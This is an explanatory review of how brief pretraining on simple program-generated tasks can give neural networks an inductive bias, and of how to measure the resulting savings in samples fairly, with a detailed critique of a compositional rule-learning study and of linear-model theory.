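# Cheap pretraining as a source of inductive bias in neural networks, and how to measure its gains fairly

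## What is an inductive bias, and how can pretraining supply one?

Cheap pretraining is a short first phase in which a neural network trains on simple tasks before the main one. A small program usually generates these tasks, such as sorting a list, closing brackets or applying a single rule. Researchers hope this phase gives the network an inductive bias, meaning a leaning towards the right kind of solution, so that it needs fewer examples of the main task. They have tried this on networks with a few dozen units and on language models with billions of parameters, and recent results on language models conflict.

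A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from some setting of the weights, usually a random one. The network produces outputs for a batch of examples, and a formula compares these with the correct outputs to give a single number, the training loss. An algorithm called the optimizer then changes the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. This repeats thousands or millions of times. A low training loss doesn't show that the network will do well on new examples, because a large network can memorise the ones it was trained on. Researchers therefore measure how well the trained network does on held-out test data, which are examples not used in training. Doing well on these examples is called generalisation.

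### The training data never settle the answer

A learner sees one example from each of two made-up categories, a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep". It must then classify a green circle. Going by colour, the circle is a dax, and going by shape, it is a fep. Both rules fit the training examples perfectly, and even a thousand more green diamonds and purple circles would not distinguish between them.

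Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, used objects like these to test learning systems. They expect people to answer "fep" in the ambiguous case, since people tend to extend a new name by shape. One further example, a purple diamond that is also a fep, rules out shape for any learner that looks for a single rule. But a learner that goes by overall resemblance to past examples gains nothing from it, because a purple diamond shares neither its colour nor its shape with the green circle. So evidence that looks decisive to a person can leave the answer open for a different kind of learner.

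Real networks can strongly favour one cue over others that fit the training data equally well. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures in which several cues, including colour, shape and size, each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues varied independently, and measured how often each network's answers matched each cue. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer, two quite different designs, matched colour nearly 100% of the time and the other cues 33.3% of the time, which is chance with three labels. A convolutional network also relied on colour, though less completely. The ranking of cues held across ten random starts. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to simplicity, because a colour rule has a shorter description than a shape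 rule and far more settings of the weights implement it.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its training data equally well. Tom Mitchell's classic 1980 definition is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than consistency with the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes this definition and notes that it uses "bias" in a narrow sense, which implies neither prejudice nor error. Mitchell also argued that every useful learner must have an inductive bias. Many rules can fit the same examples, so a learner that relies only on the examples cannot choose among them to make predictions for new cases. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) summarises the result as showing that a learning algorithm without bias cannot do better than memorisation.

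Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, separates inductive biases into restrictions, which make some solutions impossible, and soft biases, which only make them less likely. In his running example of curve fitting, a restriction allows only straight lines. A soft bias allows very wiggly curves but adds a penalty that grows with the wiggliness, so the fit stays straight when the points lie on a line and bends when a straight line fits poorly. Pretraining is a soft bias because it changes where training starts without ruling out any solution.

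### Where a bias can come from

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, list the usual sources of inductive bias: the network's architecture, how the data represent the problem, the error measure and the training algorithm. They add the weights from which training starts.

Inductive bias is easiest to see when it comes from the architecture. A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used 4,000 pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appeared only in the top right and bottom left of the canvas, and moons only in the other two quarters. At test, both could appear anywhere. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, reached 100% on the training pictures but 51.0% at test, about chance. A convolutional network reached 100% on both. It slides the same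 small filters over the whole picture, so its output depends much less on where a shape sits. In Wilson's terms, a convolutional network is a fully connected one with most connections removed and the rest forced to share weights, a restriction that helps on this task.

The training algorithm matters as well. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) makes the general case that a change of optimizer can change the kind of solution a network ends up with, besides the speed of getting there. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured something close to this. They trained a nine-layer image classifier many times over, changing only the overall size of its random starting weights. Under plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate, every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, yet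 test accuracy ran from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights down to 58.6% for the largest. Under Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step for each weight, the spread was only 4.3 points. The starting point can therefore decide how well a network generalises, and the optimizer decides how much of the starting point is still visible at the end. (Size is a crude property of random weights. Weights that hold something learned may behave differently.)

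Data from an earlier round of training can also supply a bias. A bias is by definition something beyond the training data, and examples from the first round are no evidence about the second task, but they can still affect how the network handles it. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, tested this in a network with 30 hidden units and 60 inputs, 20 each for an object's shape, colour and texture. They showed it an object new in all three respects, then three candidates that each matched the object in one respect, and recorded which candidate produced the most similar activity in the hidden units. Before training, the network had almost no preference, picking the shape match 35% of the time, the colour match 33% and the texture match 32%. Feinman and Lake then trained it on 12 examples, three from each of four categories named by shape. On new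 objects, it now picked the shape match 80% of the time. In further experiments, networks trained on colour-based categories developed a colour bias instead.

The architecture and optimizer were the same in both measurements, so the preference for shape was in the weights. This is how pretraining supplies a bias in general. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as one optimizer applied twice. It runs for a number of steps on the first dataset, and the resulting weights are the starting point for the run on the second dataset. The paper keeps the data, length and settings of the second run fixed, so the first run can affect the result only through the weights it passes on. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the first run as an alternative to random initialisation.

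For language models, "pretraining" already means the long training run on ordinary text, so Hu and colleagues call a phase before it "pre-pretraining". Fine-tuning comes last and trains the network further on a narrower task. Shinnick and colleagues use all three phases, training first on a small amount of program-generated sequences, then on web text, then on 20,000 training questions from a question-answering benchmark.

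### Reading the measurements

Sample efficiency is how much a model learns from a given number of examples. Researchers usually show it with a learning curve, which plots performance on unseen data against the number of training samples. A helpful inductive bias makes the curve rise earlier.

Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023), in *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, used such a curve to measure bias directly. Their target task was to find the remainder when a² + ab is divided by 7. They first supplied 1,000 examples with a equal to b, which fit the rules 2a² and a² + b² equally well. Then they added between 10 and 10,000 examples with different a and b. With 1,000 of these, networks that started from random weights averaged 50.6% on the test, while networks that started with a small piece transplanted from a network trained on the related rule a + ab were already close to perfect.

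The leftmost point of a learning curve is zero-shot accuracy, the model's accuracy on the target task before any training on it. This score is only meaningful relative to chance, since 25% is no better than guessing on questions with four possible answers.

Language models need other measures, because many continuations of a sentence are acceptable. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity converts this loss into a number of options. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it faced 16 equally likely tokens. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text, so researchers can use it to compare models that split text into tokens differently. A perplexity of 16 is 4 bits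 per token, or 1 bit per byte if tokens average four bytes. Lower values are better for all three measures.

The same improvement gives different percentages when measured in loss and in perplexity. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that the largest experiment of Hu and colleagues lowered the loss by around 0.6%, which is about 2% in perplexity. Neither measure captures everything a model can do. In one of Shinnick and colleagues' comparisons, answers to questions that take several steps of reasoning improved by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, while the loss on ordinary text barely differed.

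### What "cheap" can mean

A pretraining phase can be cheap in several ways. It can use few samples, like the dozen objects of Feinman and Lake. It can need little computation compared with the training that follows. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) got gains from as little as 0.1–0.3% extra tokens. It can also do without human labels, since a program that writes a sorting problem also writes its answer. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) applies the method to chemistry because labelled data are comparatively scarce there. Finally, it can reduce the need for real data that is running short, such as good text, because a program can keep generating new data.

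A method can achieve some of these savings without the others. Zhang and colleagues needed no human labels or real data, but they trained the donor network on 200,000 generated examples. Meta-learning, which searches for good starting weights by training on many small tasks, can greatly reduce the number of examples needed for a new task, but the search is long. Bencomo and colleagues cite a case in which a network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed roughly 20,000. In their own experiments, every candidate network went through 10,000 rounds of meta-learning before they chose which to train further.

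Sample counts and computing bills both leave out human effort. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) correctly say that their pretraining took little computation. They also concede that someone first has to design exercises useful for the later task, which requires knowing how that task is put together.

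### Two claims that are easy to confuse

"Pretraining helped" can mean that the network generalises better or that it needed fewer samples in total, including pretraining samples, and either can be true without the other.

On Zhang and colleagues' learning curve, the transplanted networks perform much better, but the horizontal axis counts only examples of the target task. It leaves out the donor's 200,000 examples and the 50,000 used to find the piece to transplant. The experiment achieves its purpose of showing that the transplant creates a bias, but the curve is badly misleading as a measure of total samples saved.

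Pretraining also sometimes speeds up training without improving the final result. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that object detectors trained from scratch matched pretrained ones when trained for longer. It also reports that the benefit of structured synthetic data is usually efficiency. The main result of Hu and colleagues fits this description. Their one-billion-parameter model reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens, and their method of computing such savings counts the pre-pretraining tokens.

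Different experiments test the two claims, and Jiang and colleagues run both kinds. Their additive setting tests whether a pretrained model ends up better than the baseline when both train on the same target data. Their substitutive setting gives the pretrained model less target data and measures how much less it needs to match the baseline.

Ito and colleagues pretrained a network with two hidden layers on simpler component tasks. It then scored 92.15% on the full task without training on it, compared with 23.25% for a network without pretraining and 25% for guessing. The network without pretraining needed up to 4.23 times as many samples to match the pretrained one, even counting the samples used in pretraining.

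## What did pretraining on simple rules do for a small network?

The network in that comparison had only 256 hidden units, and one copy trained in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. Ito and colleagues presented the study in 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It can't settle anything about today's language models, but it remains a clear early example of low-compute pretraining because the exercises and the target task are simple enough to check what the network learned beforehand and what it had to work out.

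### Twelve rules, 64 contexts

The target task comes from a human brain-imaging experiment. In each trial, a person receives two stimuli in sequence. Each stimulus combines bars that are red or blue and vertical or horizontal with a tone that is high or low and continuous or beeping. The person follows three rules. The sensory rule specifies the feature that matters, such as RED. The logic rule is BOTH, NOT BOTH, EITHER or NEITHER. The motor rule specifies a finger. When the rules are RED, BOTH and LEFT MIDDLE, the person presses with the left middle finger if both stimuli were red, and with the left index finger otherwise.

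Four rules of each kind give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, which Ito and colleagues call contexts. The two stimuli together have eight two-valued features, so there are 2⁸ = 256 stimulus pairs and 64 × 256 = 16,384 possible trials.

Someone who has used RED in one context and BOTH in another should be able to handle a context that joins them. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. The usual test, according to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), is to train a network on some data and test it on data that differ in a way that is trivial for anyone who combines known parts. The paper also cites Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that neural networks are unlikely to generalise like this. In the 64-context task, a learner can know every rule in advance, so that only the combinations are new.

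People do this well. The experiment's 96 participants practised four contexts for 30 minutes, then did all 64 in a scanner. They scored 87.67% on the practised contexts and 84.17% on the others. But adults already know what "red" and "both" mean, so Ito and colleagues wanted to know whether a network with comparable prior knowledge would also cope with new combinations.

The network had 28 inputs, one for each of the 12 rules and 16 for the features of the two stimuli. The inputs fed into two hidden layers of 128 units, then four outputs, one per finger, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

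### What the exercises taught

The researchers wrote one-rule and two-rule exercises. The one-rule exercises came in three kinds:

- **Motor:** the input was a single motor rule, such as LEFT MIDDLE, and the right answer was that finger. With an added NOT signal, the right answer was the left index finger.
- **Sensory:** the input was a sensory rule and one stimulus feature. With RED and a red stimulus the answer was "true", and with RED and a blue stimulus it was "false".
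- **Logic:** the input was a logic rule and two values of the same feature, such as red then blue. Here BOTH meant that the two values were the same, and EITHER was true of any pair.

The two-rule exercises joined parts of the full task, but no exercise contained all three rules. One kind combined a sensory and a motor rule with a single stimulus. For example, under RED and LEFT MIDDLE, the network had to answer "left middle" to red and "left index" to anything else. The other kind combined a logic and a sensory rule with two stimuli and required a true-or-false answer, which the network gave through two extra outputs that the researchers removed before the full task. Each stage of pretraining lasted until the network got 99% of its exercises right.

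Ito and colleagues then compared networks with different pretraining. They first tested each on all 64 contexts with no training on the full task. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on four contexts, as they had trained the human participants, and tested the networks on the other 60.

| Pretraining | All 64 contexts, no training on the full task | 60 new contexts, after training on four |
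| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.25% | 28.79% |
| One-rule exercises | 31.51% | 57.97% |
| Two-rule exercises | 70.57% | 86.79% |
| One-rule, then two-rule | 92.15% | – |

One-rule exercises alone barely helped at first. A network that kept only the motor skill and always pressed the named finger would score 50%, because the logical condition holds in half of all trials, averaged over the four logic rules. The network scored 31.51%, so even that skill did not carry over reliably to inputs with three rules and two full stimuli. One plausible reason is that the network had practised its logic and sensory answers on outputs that it then lost. Another is that the one-rule version of BOTH conflicts with the full task. Two blue stimuli made BOTH true in the exercise because they are the same, but BOTH and RED together require two red stimuli.

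The score of 70.57% also does not establish that the network applied the rules to the stimuli. The condition for BOTH fails for three quarters of the stimulus pairs, and the condition for EITHER holds for three quarters of them. NOT BOTH and NEITHER are their opposites. A network could therefore score 75% by reading the rules and ignoring the stimuli, provided that the test uses all 256 pairs equally, as the training batches did. The 92.15% from both sets of exercises does establish that the network applied the rules, since no strategy that ignores the stimuli can score that high.

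### Four contexts leave the rules tangled together

The right-hand column of the table is the better evidence of an inductive bias, because the network without pretraining reached 94.37% on its four practice contexts but only 28.79% on the new ones.

This was hard because of how the practice contexts were chosen. The four contexts together contained all 12 rules, and no two shared a rule. If RED appeared with BOTH and LEFT MIDDLE, for example, it never appeared with any other rules, so the training examples didn't isolate its effect on the answer. The network could fit every example by treating the three rules as a single name for one task, just as the learner with the green diamonds and purple circles could go by colour or by shape. Pretraining made it possible for the network to treat each rule as having its own effect.

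This also shows that a network can have a useful bias even when its score before training is low. One-rule exercises raised the score on the full task by only about 8 points at first. After four practice contexts, the same kind of pretraining raised the score by 29 points on contexts that the network had never seen. The exercises evidently left something in the weights that the network could use only after seeing a few examples of the full task.

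The order of the exercises mattered a great deal. When Ito and colleagues gave the two-rule exercises before the one-rule ones, accuracy on the full task fell to chance, even though the network had trained on the same exercises, passed the same 99% mark at each stage, and needed more samples to do so. The later exercises probably overwrote what the earlier ones had taught, although the researchers left the explanation to future work. Whatever the cause, the bias depends on what is still in the weights when the target task begins.

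Ito and colleagues describe the pretrained networks as human-like. The two-rule network scored 86.79% on new contexts, close to the participants' 84.17%. Both did best on practised contexts, then on contexts that shared two rules with a practised one, then on those that shared one. But the gaps between the participants' scores were small (84.86% with two shared rules, 83.48% with one), and similar accuracy is weak evidence that the network does the task the way people do.

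### Parallel directions inside the network

To find out what pretraining had changed inside the network, the researchers used the parallelism score, which *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced for recordings of neurons in monkeys. The score measures whether a change of rule has the same effect on the units' activity in every context.

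For example, if a network had only two hidden units, its activity in any context would be a point on a plane. Suppose that BOTH with RED puts the activity at (1, 1) and EITHER with RED puts it at (3, 1). Changing the logic rule while the motor rule stays fixed then moves the point two steps to the right. If BOTH with VERTICAL is at (1, 3) and EITHER with VERTICAL is at (3, 3), the same change of logic rule again moves the point two steps to the right. The arrows for these two moves are parallel, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. If EITHER with VERTICAL is at (1, 5) instead, the second arrow points straight up and the cosine is 0.

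The layout matters for later layers. Suppose a later layer has learned, from RED contexts only, to separate BOTH from EITHER by a vertical line through 2. In the parallel layout, the same line also separates the VERTICAL contexts correctly. In the other layout, both VERTICAL contexts fall on the BOTH side, and the network would have to learn the distinction again.

The real calculation works the same way with 128 units per layer. For a pair of logic rules there are 16 combinations of sensory and motor rule, and so 16 arrows, v₁ to v₁₆. Each arrow is the difference between the activity under one logic rule and the activity under the other. The score is the average cosine over all pairs of arrows:

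PS = (1/120) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

(The paper prints 1/16 in front of the sum, but 16 arrows form 120 pairs, and dividing by 16 would let the score be far above 1.) The researchers average this score over every pair of logic rules, and do the same for the sensory and motor rules. Bernardi and colleagues did not want to assume which conditions belonged together, so they tried every way of pairing them and kept the highest average, whereas Ito and colleagues knew the correct pairing from the design of their task.

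Random activity in a large network gives a parallelism score near zero, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A network's activity can also contain information without giving a high score. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to sort handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a simple classifier could read almost any of them from the network's activity. Only the two divisions the network was trained on stood out in the parallelism score.

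In the rule task, all three kinds of pretraining produced a higher score than no pretraining. During the combined pretraining, the score and the accuracy on the full task rose together (correlation 0.88). Ito and colleagues conclude that the parallel representations "directly facilitated" generalisation.

The correlation does not establish that. Its points come from successive moments in training, and any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. In the same study, networks that had both sets of exercises scored almost 22 points higher on the full task than networks that had only the two-rule set, but their parallelism scores were not significantly higher. Something other than parallelism, as this score measures it, must account for that gain.

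Each rule also has its own input unit, which complicates the measurement. Swapping BOTH for EITHER changes the input in exactly the same way in every context, so the inputs are perfectly parallel before the network has learned anything. To deal with this, the researchers added noise to the inputs when they computed the score, which made the values low. But a network that responds more strongly to rules will then score higher because the noise matters less, so part of the rise during training may not come from a reorganised layout.

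Later work gives a more general reason for caution. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports consistent evidence that networks encode information compositionally, and discusses why they so often fail to generalise that way. One possible reason is that a network develops this structure only for combinations it has already met. For example, word2vec, an early method, stores a separate list of numbers for each word. Training arranges these lists so that related words differ in regular ways, but nothing in the method extends the pattern to a word that was absent from training. Ito and colleagues partly guard against this problem by computing the parallelism score on three-rule contexts that the network had never trained on. Still, testing whether parallelism improves accuracy would require changing the parallelism directly and measuring the effect.

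They also compared the network with the brain scans. In people, scores for sensory rules were highest in sensory regions, scores for logic rules in association regions, which lie between the sensory and motor systems, and scores for motor rules in motor regions. In a pretrained network with three hidden layers, the sensory score peaked in the first layer, the logic score in the second, and the motor score in the last two. The match is suggestive, but some of it would be expected in any such network, because it processes the input first and its last layers have to produce a finger press.

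### How many samples did pretraining save?

Ito and colleagues got the figure of up to 4.23 times as many samples from a network without pretraining. They trained it on 60 of the 64 contexts until it got at least 90% right on those 60, and it then scored 96.02% on the other four.

"Samples" here almost certainly means presentations, so a trial counts again each time the network sees it. In a related experiment, each context received 200 training steps of 256 trials, or 51,200 samples, although a context has only 256 different trials. The pretraining exercises are so simple that, going by their description, there are at most a few hundred different ones, whereas 60 contexts contain 15,360 different trials. The saving would therefore be much larger than 4.23 if it were counted in different examples. The published figure is closer to a measure of training effort. Which count is right depends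 on whether training effort or different examples are scarcer.

The two networks' scores also come from different tests. The pretrained network scored 92.15% on all 64 contexts without having trained on any of them. The baseline scored 96.02% on just four held-out contexts, which were close to many it had trained on. Every context has nine others that differ from it in just one rule, so for each held-out context, at least six of those nine were in the baseline's training set. This kind of variety helps networks a lot. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy on images fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations in basic settings, and the fall shrank when training covered a more varied set of concepts.

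So 4.23 does not measure the saving at equal ability. The baseline ended with a higher score on an easier test. It also trained until it met a target on its training contexts, and it probably reached 92% on held-out contexts before then. A fairer comparison would stop the baseline when it first matched the pretrained network on the same held-out contexts. That would probably reduce the saving, though there is no good reason to think it would eliminate it.

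Two further experiments support a real saving. In both, the researchers added contexts to the training set one at a time and tested each network on the contexts still unseen. In one, every network trained until it reached 90% accuracy on its training contexts, so better results on unseen contexts can't come from having learned the training contexts better. But the networks may have used different numbers of samples. In the other, every network got 200 steps per context, which fixes the number of target samples but lets accuracy on the training contexts differ. The pretrained networks generalised better in both experiments, so the choice of stopping rule doesn't explain the result.

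The pretraining exercises used samples, so the network without pretraining was more efficient when there were few contexts. But after only seven contexts, the pretrained networks had the better ratio of samples to accuracy on new contexts. The exact crossing point deserves little weight because the ratio divides rescaled samples by rescaled accuracy plus a fixed constant, and a different constant could move the crossing. The supplement also gives the sample totals only as curves and doesn't separately report how many samples the exercises used.

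### How far the result reaches

Ito and colleagues suggest that networks with no prior knowledge "cannot compositionally generalize". Their own baseline contradicts this, since it reached 96.02% on contexts it had never seen. It could not generalise from four contexts, but with 60, the training data separate the rules from one another and an ordinary network learns to recombine them. Pretraining provided the same ability much earlier, which is a gain in sample efficiency but a smaller claim than the paper's.

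The word "zero-shot" also needs care in this study. The network had no training on three-rule trials, but it had met every rule, and the two-rule exercises were close to the full task cut into overlapping halves. It learned to use a logic rule, a sensory rule and two stimuli to decide true or false, and to use a sensory rule, a motor rule and a stimulus to choose a finger. Joining the two halves is still an achievement, because a network can easily learn both and fail to connect them, as the reversed order shows. But the study did not test the network on a thirteenth rule that it had never met.

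The exercises also depended on the researchers knowing how the task was built. They mention other approaches that need less of this knowledge. One starts the network from very small random weights, which also pushes it towards abstract representations, but training then takes a lot of compute. Another builds separate modules into the network so that it can reuse them across tasks.

All 64 contexts belong to one type of task, so the researchers call for tests in other settings. They also want comparisons with other training methods such as meta-learning, which is a serious rival. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) notes that Lake and Baroni reached human-like recombination in 2023 with a network meta-learned specifically for that skill. That network was not tested on the 64 contexts, so the result doesn't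 show which method would need fewer samples there.

Two members of the original team later helped to build a broader test. Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *Generic COG (gCOG)*, released a dataset for measuring how well models recombine what they know in tasks that mix different kinds of input. *COGITAO* goes further, with a program that generates grid puzzles from 28 transformations and can chain them to any chosen depth. It describes recombining learned concepts as still a key challenge for state-of-the-art models. Puzzles like these would be a harder test of pretraining on one-rule and two-rule exercises, because longer chains contain more combinations that the exercises have not covered.

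## Why can pretraining reduce the number of examples a later task needs?

Even for a network as small as Ito and colleagues', nobody can calculate in advance how many examples the pretraining exercises should save. The calculation is possible for simpler models. In the simplest, linear regression, pretraining changes only the point from which training starts, so the number of examples saved depends on how close that point is to the right answer.

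### Starting closer to the answer

A linear model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Call the correct weights w* and the weights at the start of training w₀. Suppose the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and w* gives the exact answer for every example. Each training example then gives one equation for the d unknown weights. If the number of examples n is smaller than d, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly.

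Plain gradient descent ends at the fitting solution nearest to w₀. For a training input x, each step adds a small multiple of x to the weights if the prediction is too low and subtracts one if it is too high. So after any number of steps, the total change in the weights is a combination of the n training inputs. *Fit without fear* (2021) uses this to show that training from zero reaches the smallest fitting solution, and the same reasoning works from any other starting point.

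The final weights, ŵ, give the right answer on every training input, and so does w*. The difference between ŵ and w* therefore gives zero on each input, which means it is perpendicular to all of them. So the gap between w₀ and w* splits into two perpendicular parts. Training removes the part in the space spanned by the training inputs and leaves the other unchanged. Any other solution that fits the training data differs from ŵ by a vector that is also perpendicular to the training inputs, so by Pythagoras's theorem it lies farther from w₀ than ŵ does.

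The n random inputs span n of the d dimensions, and no direction is special. On average, then, a share n/d of the gap's squared length lies in the part that training closes. What remains is the error:

expected error = (1 − n/d) × |w* − w₀|²

The last factor is the squared distance between the starting weights and the correct weights. The squared distance that remains equals the average squared error on a new example, because the inputs are independent and have variance 1. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derive the same formula, with an extra term for noise, for linear models that learn one task after another.

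Suppose d = 1,000 and the correct weights have length 1, so a model starting from zero is at squared distance 1 from them. Setting the formula equal to the desired error gives the number of examples needed.

| Start of training | Squared distance from w* | Examples for error 0.1 | Examples for error 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights zero | 1 | 900 | 990 |
| Pretrained on a similar task | 0.2 | 500 | 950 |
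| Pretrained on a less similar task | 1.5 | 933 | 993 |

The last row is a case of negative transfer, in which pretraining makes later learning worse than a fresh start. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, worked out when this happens. They assume that pretraining has learned the source task perfectly and that the correct weights for the two tasks both have length 1 and meet at an angle θ. The squared distance between the weights is then 2 − 2 cos θ. Pretraining helps only if this is below 1, which requires a cosine above 1/2, or an angle under 60 degrees. The "similar" task in the table has a cosine of 0.9 and the "less similar" one a cosine of 0.25, so a source task can do harm even when its cosine with the target is positive. Tahir and colleagues proved the result for deep linear networks, which stack several linear layers, and their error formula without noise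 is the one above.

The table also shows that the saving shrinks as the required accuracy rises. Pretraining on the similar task saves 400 examples at an error of 0.1 but only 40 at an error of 0.01. Every learning curve in this model is a straight line that reaches zero at n = 1,000, whatever the starting weights, so the curves get closer together as the error falls. With more examples than weights, only one solution fits, and the starting weights make no difference.

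A good start also doesn't replace a fixed number of examples. A model that starts from zero and sees 800 examples has an error of 0.2, the same as the pretrained model before it has seen any. But the first model needs only 100 more examples to reach 0.1, while the pretrained one needs 500. The first model's error lies entirely in the 200 dimensions that its examples haven't covered, while the pretrained model's error is spread over all 1,000, so each new example removes a larger share of the first model's error.

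Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2024) show in *Universality in Transfer Learning for Linear Models* that if the variance of the noise in the answers is at least as large as the pretrained model's starting error, fitting the new examples exactly always makes the model worse. With less noise, there is a best number of examples. For a starting error of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.04, their formula gives a lowest error of 0.139, at about 553 examples, so the model never reaches 0.1. A model that starts from zero weights has a lowest error of 0.36, at 800 examples. Pretraining still helps a lot here, though part of the difference comes from fitting noisy examples exactly, which a penalty on large weights would discourage. The paper also shows that the formula holds for many inputs that don't follow a bell curve. It is exact only when the inputs have equal variance, and otherwise the true error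 is higher.

### Sharing features between many tasks

In the linear model, pretraining helps only if the old task and the new one have nearly the same answer. Tasks with different answers can still share features, the intermediate quantities from which a learner can compute those answers. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gave an early theory of this case, using handwriting as an example. Removing small rotations and shifts from an image helps with recognising every character, so a learner that discovers this step on some characters will learn the rest faster. A bias learned on a single task is likely to fit only that task, so the learner has to train on many.

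Baxter proved that when a learner trains on T related tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each grows no faster than a + b/T. Here a is the number needed when the right features are already known, and b measures how complex the possible sets of features are. If a is 5 and b is 5,000, and constant factors are ignored, the bound is 5,005 examples for one task alone, 55 each for 100 tasks, and 10 each for 1,000 tasks. Baxter and Bartlett also trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

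Baxter's result concerns the examples needed for each practice task. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, give a bound for a new task that arrives later. In their basic setting, every example has d inputs, and one fixed d-by-k table of numbers turns these into k features, with k much smaller than d. All tasks share the table, and each task has its own k weights on the features. The learner first estimates the table from the source tasks. It then freezes the table and fits only the k weights of the new task. Up to constants and logarithms, the error on the new task is at most

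noise variance × (dk / source samples + k / target samples).

The formula amounts to counting unknowns. Estimating p unknown numbers by regression from N noisy examples leaves an error of about p/N times the noise variance. The table contains dk unknown numbers, and all the source examples can help estimate them. The new task adds only k more. Without the shared table, the learner would have to estimate d numbers from the target examples alone, for an error of about d divided by the number of target examples, times the noise variance.

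With d = 1,000, k = 5 and a noise variance of 1, a learner that starts from scratch needs about 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 examples to reach an error of 0.05. With shared features, let each of the two terms contribute 0.025. The target task then needs 5 / 0.025 = 200 examples, and the source tasks need 5,000 / 0.025 = 200,000. Even unlimited source data would only bring the target's share down to 100. (These numbers are larger than those in the table above because the answers are now very noisy.)

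Pretraining saves the learner 19,800 target examples but uses 200,000 source examples. This is worthwhile if a program can generate the source examples with very little compute, or if more than ten later tasks use the same features. Otherwise, pretraining uses more examples than it saves.

The bound holds only if the source tasks together use all k features. If none of them uses the fifth feature, no number of source examples will teach it. There must also be at least 2k source tasks, each with more than about d examples. In the example above, fifty tasks with 4,000 examples each would be enough if the constants are favorable. Du and colleagues added the requirement that the tasks cover all k features because earlier theory assumed only that the tasks were random draws from some collection. Under that assumption alone, extra examples of the same few tasks cannot push the error below a certain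 level.

Freezing the features also limits how low the error can go if they are slightly wrong. Tahir and colleagues calculated the error for a network whose pretrained layers keep only the one feature that the source task needs. If the cosine similarity between the source and target is 0.9, this network's error gets close to 0.19 after a handful of noise-free examples and never falls below that. A network trained from scratch has a lower error after about 810 examples.

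People often train only a small part of a large pretrained model for a later task. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) prove, within a framework modelled on such methods, that a better pretrained model reduces the number of examples the later task needs.

### Reusing old features and learning new ones

Full fine-tuning changes the features as well, so a theory of it has to explain which old features a network keeps and when it learns new ones. Researchers study this in a diagonal linear network, a two-layer model in which each input has its own first-layer weight a and second-layer weight b, giving it an effective weight of ab. The network computes a linear function, but it learns differently from a linear model because training changes the product ab at a speed proportional to a² + b². Suppose pretraining has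 left a = 1 for one input and a = 0.1 for another, and someone then resets every b to zero. The first input's effective weight will respond to new examples 100 times faster than the second's.

Such a network outputs zero when fine-tuning begins, so its zero-shot performance is no better than that of an untrained network. The benefit of pretraining appears only in the learning curve during fine-tuning. The one-rule exercises of Ito and colleagues had a similar but milder delayed effect.

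Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out which solution the diagonal network reaches if pretraining starts from extremely small weights. Among all solutions that fit the new examples, fine-tuning reaches the one with the smallest total penalty, which is a sum of one term per input. If pretraining gave an input an effective weight p, and the new weight β is small compared with p, the input's term is close to β²/|p|. If pretraining hardly used the input, the term is roughly proportional to |β|, with a multiplier that increases as p shrinks. By their formula, a new weight of 1 adds about 0.93 to the penalty if the input's pretrained weight was 1, and about 8.6 if it was 0.01.

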